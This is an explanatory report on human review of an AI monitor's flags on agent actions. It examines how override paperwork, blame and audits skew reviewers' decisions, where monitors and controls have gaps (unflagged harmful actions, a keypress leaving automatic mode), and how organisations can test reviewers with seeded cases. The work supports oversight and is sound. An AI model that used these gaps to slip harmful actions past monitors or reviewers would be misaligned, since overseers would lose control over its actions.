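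Later results are more favourable to the default. The county replaced the model in November 2018, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that investigations of children whom the new version classed as high-risk increased substantially. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that investigation rates rose mainly at the highest scores, and they think the default played an important part. However, staff were also seeing a risk score for the first time, so the study can't separate the effect of the default from the effect of the score. Two of the study's three authors helped to build the tool.

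A software fault provides better evidence about whether staff can resist a wrong recommendation. For part of the time the first version was in use, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and showed incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Most of the errors were small, so this doesn't establish that staff would catch every serious one.

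*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that the county presents supervisors' discretion as an essential safeguard. It seems to have been one when the scores were faulty. But the staff had details from the call and could look up the family's records. A reviewer of AI flags who sees only a command and a one-line warning has much less information for questioning the monitor, so the same sign-off requirement could lead that reviewer to accept almost every flag. Even in Allegheny, some staff told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

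Spain's VioGén system appears to have had a stricter rule. Police use it to assess the danger to women who report abuse by a partner or former partner, and its rating affects how much protection the women receive. The Eticas foundation, which audited the system externally, reported in 2022 that officers could raise the rating but not lower it, and that they left it unchanged in about 95% of cases. Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025, so the rule may have changed.

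A ban on lowering ratings prevents a hurried officer from dismissing a serious threat that the software has detected, but it doesn't help a woman whose initial rating is too low. Her safety depends on an officer raising the rating, which means disagreeing with the software and finding the resources to protect her. If officers almost never change the rating, the more worrying cases among the 95% are those where it was too low. An AI company that requires two people to dismiss a flag has a similar gap, because the second person doesn't help catch harmful actions that the monitor never flagged.

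### What each decision should record

When one choice requires more paperwork than the other, the simplest remedy is to require the same short record for both. Under the earlier threshold rule, equal paperwork cancels out and doesn't make checking any less worthwhile. A 30-second note on each of the 1,089 flags would take about nine hours. AWS recommends recording the reviewer, the reason and the time for every decision, so both choices require the same record. US bank regulators have said a short statement is usually enough when a bank closes an alert.

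Even if both choices require equal notes, accepting the flag on the shared folder is harder, because the reviewer still has to find the owner and wait for a reply. Speeding up that step, for instance with a button that sends the owner the command and a question, would do more to equalise the choices than lengthening the override form. The software can also record which files the reviewer opened, which takes the reviewer no effort and is more informative than a menu where everyone picks the first option.

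Requiring a longer written reason is useful when a colleague will read it and when flags of that kind are rare, as in the antibiotic trial. Supervisors in Allegheny also had to justify their overrides in writing, but they kept overriding, probably because they believed they had a good reason to close the case, whereas the doctors had no good reason to prescribe the antibiotic. The requirement also depends on the reader knowing enough to reject a bad reason.

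For serious cases, a company can ask for a second reader. Mock jurors placed less blame on the radiologist who read a scan twice, but that experiment didn't test whether a second reading finds more bleeds. In principle it should, because two reviewers who each find 70% of real problems would together find 91% if their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes will often be related, however, because both see the same incomplete case file and the second reviewer may defer to the first. The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the first one's answer, and ideally should have access to different information, such as the folder's owner. At half an hour each, second readings of the 20 most serious flags would take ten hours, compared with 545 hours for the whole queue.

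A company can also promise not to punish an override if the reviewer made and recorded the agreed checks. In the earlier example, blaming reviewers only for misses that nobody had checked raised the time they would spend on an imperfect check from 27 minutes to 42. Research on accountability supports the general idea, though results for experienced professionals are mixed. The promise has to cover overrides that turn out badly, because those are the ones for which reviewers need protection. It also has to depend on what the reviewer examined, or people will write long notes to protect themselves, as bank analysts did.

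Showing the monitor's error rate takes little effort, and it made mock jurors more lenient towards a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. An experiment by Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, suggests that reviewers might benefit too. An algorithm passed 150 pictures of galaxies to 226 people, who classified them as smooth or not smooth. When most of the pictures belonged to one class, people made more mistakes on that class, whichever it was.

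Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In a queue where eleven flags in twelve are false alarms, such doubts would lead a reviewer to accept too many false alarms. If this explanation is right, telling reviewers what mix to expect should help. However, the explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of an unfamiliar task. Studies of baggage screening and mammography have also found a different problem, in which people overlook targets because they are rare.

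A single error rate for the whole monitor could also mislead. If 8.3% of all flags are real but 60% of flags about shared drives are, a reviewer who remembers only the first figure will be too quick to dismiss a flag about a shared drive. The reviewer should therefore see the rate for that kind of flag, beside an estimate of the harm from dismissing a real one.

### Recommending less often

A company can also change when the monitor makes a recommendation. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where people suffer an extra penalty for wrongly overriding a "safe" recommendation, the designer should give that recommendation less often than without the penalty. They prove this for small penalties, under some assumptions about how the person's information relates to the algorithm's. The penalty makes each "safe" recommendation distort the person's decision, so the designer reserves these recommendations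 for cases where the algorithm is more confident.

The earlier example, in which an item is harmful if the person's and the algorithm's scores add up to at least 1, shows how much this helps. Here the person decides about every item, flagged or not, and the designer can move the algorithm's cut-off. The table compares designs when both kinds of error are equally bad and a wrong override carries an extra penalty of 2. The model comes from McLaughlin and Spiess, and the percentages follow from it.

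| Design | Share of items flagged | Share of all decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flag above 0.5, no penalty for wrong overrides | 50% | 12.5% |
| Flag above 0.5, with the penalty | 50% | 14.1% |
| Flag above 0.56, with the penalty | 44% | 13.9% |
| Add a neutral "don't know" message, with the penalty | 29% | 8.9% |

Flagging less often recovers very little of the accuracy lost to the penalty. Adding a neutral "don't know" message helps much more, but mainly because three messages carry more information than two. Even without a penalty, the third message would cut errors from 12.5% to 8.3%. The benefit is somewhat larger with the penalty, because the person can freely use their own judgement on items marked "don't know".

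McLaughlin and Spiess also consider an algorithm that normally shows its full risk score, which people treat as a recommendation. Hiding the score when it is close to the middle can improve decisions, even though it gives people less information. In another of their examples, the outcome is partly random, so even a person with all the information and no penalty would be wrong a third of the time. A penalty of 2 raises the error rate from 33.3% to 35.4%, and hiding roughly the middle two-fifths of the scores lowers it to 34.0%.

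This is theory, and it depends on nobody being blamed for contradicting a score they never saw. After an incident, investigators would probably find the hidden score in the monitor's records and ask why nobody acted on it. In the model, a person still decides about items without a recommendation, but an AI company usually lets unflagged actions through. To apply the idea, the company would have to send borderline actions to a reviewer with a neutral request to look at them, because raising the monitor's cut-off would let those actions through unseen.

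### Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

Sending an item to a person is worthwhile only if the person is likely enough to improve on the automatic decision. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, include the reviewer's accuracy in the rule that decides which cases to send. Their software sends a case to review when

chance that the software is wrong × harm from that error > cost of review + chance that the reviewer is wrong × average harm from the reviewer's error

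The rule was tested on software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The penalty was 100 units for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, and the reviewers were simulated. On the days that the software sent to review, its own predictions were right about 93% of the time, so a reviewer who was right less often lowered the overall accuracy.

With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, a rule designed for a perfect reviewer led to an average cost of 1.994 a day. Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes reduced that to 1.563, partly by sending 37% of days to review instead of 44%. The average cost fell to 0.596 a day when the software worked without a reviewer and issued warnings on weaker evidence. When misses are much worse than false alarms, changing the automatic cut-off can help more than adding an unreliable reviewer.

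The same reasoning applies to the flag with an 8.3% chance of being real. Letting the action through without review has an expected loss of 0.74 hours. A half-hour review improves on this only if the reviewer is right more than about 85% of the time, assuming equal accuracy on real problems and false alarms. If the review takes ten minutes, 65% accuracy is enough. A better case file makes reviews quicker and more accurate, so it could justify reviews that would otherwise waste time.

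Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well reviewers handle a real queue, because a reviewer who overrides every flag will usually be right. A company would need to know separately how often its reviewers miss real problems and how often they accept false alarms. Pesenti and colleagues' experiment shows that these rates also depend on which cases reviewers receive, so they can change whenever the company changes the rule.

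### When a miss would be catastrophic

The case for making overrides difficult is strongest for actions such as leaking a model that could help people build weapons. If a miss would be 9,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should override only when the chance that the flag is real is below about 1 in 9,000. Nobody can judge probabilities that finely by reading a transcript, and the experiments on cut-offs suggest that people adjust them too little even when they know which error is worse. The reviewer also bears almost none of the harm from a miss and may have an impatient colleague waiting for the answer. A rule that prevents the reviewer from overriding a flag alone protects against both misjudgement and pressure.

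Ordinary checking can't solve this problem. Suppose a flag has an 8.3% chance of being real. If a check that catches 70% of real problems finds nothing, the chance falls only to 2.6%. A second, independent check that also finds nothing reduces it to 0.8%, which is still about 70 times too high to justify an override. A single check would have to catch about 99.9% of real problems to justify one. For such actions, the sensible default is to refuse and have the agent do the task another way, provided that a refusal does little harm.

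This argument supports a strict decision threshold but gives little support to long forms, which can discourage checking. If the company wants more caution, it can block that kind of action by default and tell reviewers how certain they must be before allowing it. Everyone can then see and debate the standard. Caution that comes from a tedious form depends on the reviewer's patience that day, and it disappears if somebody finds a quicker way to fill in the form.

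Anthropic's "hard denies" are close to the better design. The classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending a company's code or secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add more rules that block actions even when their own users ask for them. The weak point is that leaving automatic mode takes a keypress and brings back ordinary approval prompts, so for the most serious actions an organisation would need a control that one hurried user can't switch off.

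A second person is still useful, because a threshold can't protect against a reviewer who is careless, under pressure or acting in bad faith. But if a rule prevents people from overriding a flag alone, they need a quick way to reach someone with the authority to help, at any hour when urgent work might happen. Otherwise, the rule will cause delays like those in the warfarin trial.

### What EU law requires

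Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes many uses in policing, hiring and access to public services. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation.

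The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the system, especially when it gives recommendations for people to act on. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

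Article 14 does not require overriding to be as easy as agreeing, or set any other limit on the effort it takes. A company could require a 48-minute form for each override and still argue that its reviewers were able to override. A regulator could reply that oversight is not effective if hardly any reviewer has time to do so. Compliance is more doubtful under a rule like the one reported for VioGén, because an officer who can't lower a rating can't reverse that output at all. A defender of such a rule could still cite the words "appropriate and proportionate" where the aim is to protect victims.

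These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but changes that EU legislators agreed in 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A monitor that only checks a coding agent's commands would usually not count as high-risk, but one that an employer also uses to evaluate its staff could, because the Act lists the monitoring and evaluation of workers as a high-risk use.

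## How can an organisation find out whether costs are distorting its reviews?

An organisation can't judge from the override rate whether its reviewers make good decisions, even when it compares teams that handle the same mix of flags. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 flags, of which 83 are real, and each team overrides 600. One team could still have overridden many more of the real flags than the other.

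| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overridden | 600 | 600 |
| Real flags overridden, out of 83 | 10 (12%) | 60 (72%) |
| False alarms overridden, out of 917 | 590 (64%) | 540 (59%) |
| False alarms among the 400 accepted flags | 327 | 377 |

Both teams override 60% of their flags, but team B lets through six times as many real problems. Overriding 600 flags at random would let through about 50 real problems on average, so team B does worse than chance.

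To tell which kind of team it has, an organisation needs to know the right answer for some real flags and some false alarms. A high error rate alone doesn't show that costs are causing the errors, because team B might be badly trained or short of information. The organisation also has to find out whether the error rate changes when the costs change.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test item with a known right answer that an organisation places in the review queue unannounced. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Software called threat image projection adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added a threat. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score too low, and some airports reward or penalise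 screeners for their scores.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A score based on a few images mostly reflects luck, because some images are much harder than others. On average, a screener had to see about 125 images in half a year before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. It took about 214 images to reach 80%, the recommended minimum when a low score has consequences for the screener.

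The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items, but a higher share of the projected ones. Seeded cases are therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

One reason for the gap may be that some projected threats look fake, for instance because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that about one image in six had such a flaw. The effect was small, with an estimate that screeners would have missed 12.8% of projected threats without the badly aligned images, instead of 11.7%.

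Familiarity with the test items may be a bigger problem. Over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found more and more of the projected threats, and the scores became less useful for telling screeners apart. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned the images. An AI company that kept reusing the same few seeded commands could not be sure whether its reviewers had improved or had learned the commands.

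The people who run a test can also give it away to reviewers. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, describes covert tests that local staff ran at American airports. Screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports. Airports had struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise, and some used new hires or staff from other government agencies. GAO also found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no data from projected images in 2013. Some had switched off the image projection system because it didn't work with their new X-ray machines.

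Seeding changes the work it measures, because it makes threats less rare, and rarity is one reason people overlook them. The US agency that employs the screeners later concluded that projection helped keep them vigilant but didn't provide the right information for designing their training. An AI company's reviewers might likewise do better while it is testing them, and the company would then overestimate how well they do without the tests.

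Because airport projection only adds threats, it measures just how often screeners miss them. A screener who rejected every bag would get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false alarm rate from ordinary bags, since screeners also reject bags for reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. A company that wants to know whether an override form makes its reviewers too cautious needs to seed harmless flagged cases as well as harmful ones.

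Suppose a company seeds 100 harmless flags and its reviewers override 60. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.10

The true override rate for flags like these is therefore roughly 60%, plus or minus 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, because the reviewers are accepting around four in ten of the flags they should dismiss. Halving the margin of error would take 400 seeded flags.

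If seeded cases make up 3% of a weekly queue of 1,089 flags, the company can place about 33 a week. It would need three weeks to place 100 cases shared across the team, but about 30 weeks to give 100 cases to each of ten reviewers. To find out whether a form distorts decisions, the company can start with the team's average.

Someone also has to decide what the right answers are. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest either constructing cases so that the answer is known by design or having people judge past cases with plenty of time. A company could build pairs of cases that differ by one fact. For example, an agent might try to delete a folder that belongs to the engineer who made the request in one case and to another team in the other. A reviewer who never looks up the owner will treat the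 two cases alike.

A seeded flag must also appear to involve the usual work and inconvenience. Suppose the test ends as soon as a reviewer clicks "escalate", so that nobody has to write a report or wake a colleague. If half of the dangerous-looking flags are tests, reviewers will learn that escalating often leads to no extra work, and the tests will hide the reluctance that the company wants to measure.

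### Blind second review

An organisation can also have a second person review some of the same flags without knowing what the first person decided. The sample should mix accepted and overridden flags so that the second reviewer can't guess the earlier decision. If the second reviewer has the same evidence but no forms to fill in and no blame to fear, a consistent difference between their decisions may be due to those costs.

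The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number, because plenty of disagreement is normal. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky, with a kappa score of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Suppose two reviewers disagree about 30 of 100 randomly chosen flags. If both require the same strength of evidence, each should be the more cautious one in about 15 of those cases. If the first reviewer was more cautious in 25, the imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance, and an override form is an obvious possible cause.

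However, the second reviewer may simply have had more time. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what people find when they have enough time and resources. This comparison measures the effect of haste. To isolate the effect of paperwork, the second reviewer should work at the usual speed. Neither comparison reveals problems that both reviewers miss because the case file lacks a crucial fact.

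Companies may be tempted to audit only overrides, because a wrong override lets harm through. Doing so creates the very cost that the audit is supposed to detect, just as it does when auditors recheck only the posts that content moderators leave up. Take the earlier reviewer, who overrides flags with up to a 10% chance of being real because a miss takes nine hours to repair and a false alarm takes one. The company now audits one override in ten, and the reviewer would give up 50 hours to avoid being caught in a mistake. On average, this adds 5 hours of blame to each miss:

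threshold = 1 / (1 + 9 + 5) ≈ 0.067

The reviewer would have overridden a flag with an 8.3% chance of being real before the audit began, and now accepts it.

Auditing both kinds of decision helps, but equal penalties don't restore the original threshold. If a wrong acceptance also brings 5 hours of expected blame, the threshold rises to (1 + 5) / (1 + 5 + 9 + 5), or 0.30. The reviewer then overrides too much, because the penalties are equal although one mistake does nine times as much harm as the other. The threshold stays at 0.10 only if the penalties have the same nine-to-one ratio. A company can avoid this problem by using the audit to improve its review process rather than to score individual reviewers.

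### Unflagged items and decision times

A company also needs to check some of the actions that its monitor didn't flag. Otherwise, it could raise the monitor's cut-off, see fewer false alarms and better results from its reviewers, and not notice that the monitor was missing more of the harmful actions.

Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare harm. In the earlier example, the monitor left 98,911 actions unflagged, and ten of them were harmful. A reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one. If they read 300 and found nothing, up to 1% of unflagged actions, or almost 1,000, could still plausibly be harmful. The company would learn more from the same effort by sampling actions that scored just below the monitor's cut-off, though it would still miss harm that the monitor scored as completely safe.

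Decision times are much easier to collect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a deliberate defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

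Part of the difference must be the time spent fixing the defect, so the study doesn't show that making people spend longer would help them find more. But participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing when they caught a defect (62% compared with 43%), which suggests that they were reading or thinking. Their confidence was a much worse guide, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. A company that asked its reviewers how sure they were would probably learn little about which decisions to recheck.

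Another result from the study suggests that the alertness produced by a seeded case may not last. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are very small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

Some false alarms are obvious, so a short decision time isn't always a bad sign. A company should compare times for the same kind of flag and separate the time spent reading the case from the time spent on forms. Otherwise, a long override form could make careless overrides look careful. Reviewers who know the company is timing them can also leave a case open while they do something else.

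All these comparisons are more informative if software assigns flags to reviewers at random. Every reviewer then gets a similar mix, so large differences in override rates must come from the reviewers or their working conditions. A company could, for example, assign non-urgent flags at random to the day shift or the night shift. If the night shift overrides many more, one possible reason is that accepting a flag means waking somebody. Another is tiredness, so the company would have to check whether the gap shrinks when night staff can escalate without a phone call.

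### When a decision hides the outcome

An organisation can't rely on what happened after each decision instead of running these tests, because the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. For example, nobody sees what a blocked command would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

The outcomes visible after overrides can be misleading, as the two teams from the start of the section show. Team A overrode 600 flags, of which 10 (1.7%) were real. Of the flags team B overrode, 10% were real. An organisation that looked only at these outcomes would conclude that team B's monitor was six times as precise as team A's, although both teams had the same monitor and 8.3% of its flags were real.

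Outcomes can be hidden whether or not the decision-maker intervenes. As *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out, courts see whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them, while child welfare agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports they investigate. An AI company has an advantage if its monitor reads the record after an agent has acted, because the action has already happened whatever the reviewer decides. Even when a reviewer blocks an action, the company can often ask the engineer or the folder's owner whether it would have done harm. It should do this for a random sample of accepted flags, since reviewers are likely to follow up only the ones that already worry them.

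### What judges do with the freedom to override

Courts can't know what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) got around this by using the near-random assignment of bail cases to judges. They examined 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

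The study compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. It counts a failure, which it calls misconduct, when a released defendant missed court or was arrested again. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the study compares those decisions with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as least risky. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but wants to release more of them will do exactly as well as the algorithm.

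Judges had detained some of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, so the economists had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this by comparing strict and lenient judges, because the judges received similar mixes of defendants. In an invented example, judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of a group see misconduct among 11%, 12% and 13% of those they release. Extending that line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. The economists repeated this for groups below different risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each release rate.

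They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing defendants at random, although that figure has a wide margin of error. These results depended on random assignment. Simple best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants would have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

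The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

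These results weaken the case for making overrides easier. If most reviewers choose the wrong flags to override, they will make more mistakes when overriding is easier. But making it hard also discourages the few who improve on the machine, and a company can't identify them by their override rates, which didn't predict skill among the judges. Past performance did help to predict later performance, but with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably.

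The study is a less direct guide to AI monitoring than the 90% figure suggests. In roughly half of the overrides, judges were more cautious than the algorithm and detained people it would have released, whereas a reviewer who overrides a flag is being less cautious than the monitor. Always following the bail algorithm would also have been workable, but a company can't accept every flag from a monitor that is wrong eleven times out of twelve. And because the study holds each judge's release rate fixed, it doesn't address whether blame or paperwork led judges to release too few people or too many.

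An AI company should also be careful about copying the method. A very good reviewer might override 92% of flags and let almost no harm through, because nearly all the real problems are among the other 8%. Fitting a straight line to the results of several such reviewers would suggest that the monitor's flags were almost all false. The line worked better for bail because misconduct rose only slightly with the algorithm's risk scores, and many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Estimation is also harder when reviewers have information that the software lacks. For that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate. Investigating a sample of blocked actions is usually simpler.

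### How reviewers' mistakes get into the monitor

A monitor trained on reviewers' decisions can learn the distortions in them, much like the software that learns from security analysts. A company can also misjudge how accurate its current monitor is if it relies on those decisions to measure it.

Suppose an override form leads a reviewer to accept a false flag. The system blocks the action, nobody finds out that it was harmless, and the log records a correct flag. In the example of the two teams, each log contains 400 accepted flags out of 1,000. If the company treats every accepted flag as correct, it will believe the monitor's precision is 40%, almost five times the true figure.

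The company may then tell reviewers that 40% of flags are real. If reviewers should override a flag only when it has less than a 10% chance of being real, those who believe the 40% figure will need much stronger evidence to override one. They will uphold more false flags, which the company will count as correct, and the monitor's apparent precision will rise again. Showing reviewers the monitor's error rate helps only if the company has measured it independently of their decisions.

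Retraining a monitor on review records can make it worse. Team A labelled 88% of the real problems and 36% of the false alarms as harmful, so a new monitor could still learn something from its records. Team B labelled 28% of the real problems and 41% of the false alarms as harmful, so a monitor trained on its records would, on average, learn to treat harmless actions as more suspicious than harmful ones. It would then flag more actions like the false alarms and fewer like the real problems, and reviewers would never see many of the cases that could correct it.

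Using only decisions on which reviewers agree doesn't necessarily solve this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes learning from people's decisions where they are consistent and from observed outcomes elsewhere. That makes sense if people agree because the answer is clear. But if reviewers have to fill in a form to override a flag, they may agree because they all want to avoid the form.

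A company can break the feedback loop by recording whether anyone established that each flag was correct. "Accepted without checking" and "confirmed harmful" should be separate entries, because only the second is good evidence that the monitor was right. The company also has to keep seeded test cases out of the training data, or the next monitor may learn to recognise them.

### Changing the cost and watching the errors

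The most direct way to find out whether a cost distorts decisions is to vary it at random. A company could require an override form for a random half of its flags and compare how reviewers handle the seeded cases in each half. It could test a manager's sign-off or an incident report in the same way. A company can change one thing at a time, whereas the Kentucky law that Albright studied introduced recommendations and spoken reasons together.

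The invented results below show why the test needs both harmful and harmless seeded cases. The last column gives the hours lost at each pair of rates for the usual queue of 90 real flags and 999 false alarms, counting nine hours for each miss and one for each accepted false alarm. It leaves out the time reviewers spend on checks and forms.

| Result | Harmful flags overridden | Harmless flags overridden | Hours lost |
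|---|---|---|---|
| No form | 30% | 90% | 343 |
| Form makes reviewers more careful | 15% | 90% | 221 |
| Form makes reviewers accept more of everything | 15% | 60% | 521 |

The form halves misses in both the second and third rows, so a company that seeded only harmful cases would call it a success in both. But in the third row, the form increases the total loss by half.

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall from 30% to 15%, the company would need about 120 harmful seeded cases with the form and 120 without it. About 30 harmless cases in each group would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 60%. At 33 seeded cases a week, the test would take about nine weeks. It would take longer if a few reviewers made most of the decisions, because one person's habits could then sway the result.

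A test of that length would also help show whether the effect lasts. Reviewers might write thoughtful reasons in the first week and "looks fine" by the sixth, so the company should compare the early results with the later ones.

The company also has to decide whether to randomise by flag or by week. If the form appears on some flags and not others, reviewers may assume that flags with a form are more serious. Telling them that the software chooses at random should reduce this. Alternatively, each reviewer could work with the form in some weeks and without it in others. This is closer to how a permanent rule would feel, but it gives the company fewer independent comparisons.

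Research offers little guidance on what such a test would find. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most experiments on AI oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study oversight in real workplaces.

Real flags would have to follow the same random rule as the seeded ones, because otherwise reviewers could spot the tests by their paperwork. This makes the experiment unsuitable for flags where a single miss could be catastrophic. A company shouldn't remove a second person's approval from half of those flags, but it could test an additional safeguard on half of them, or try different rules in a practice queue where no real action depends on the answer.
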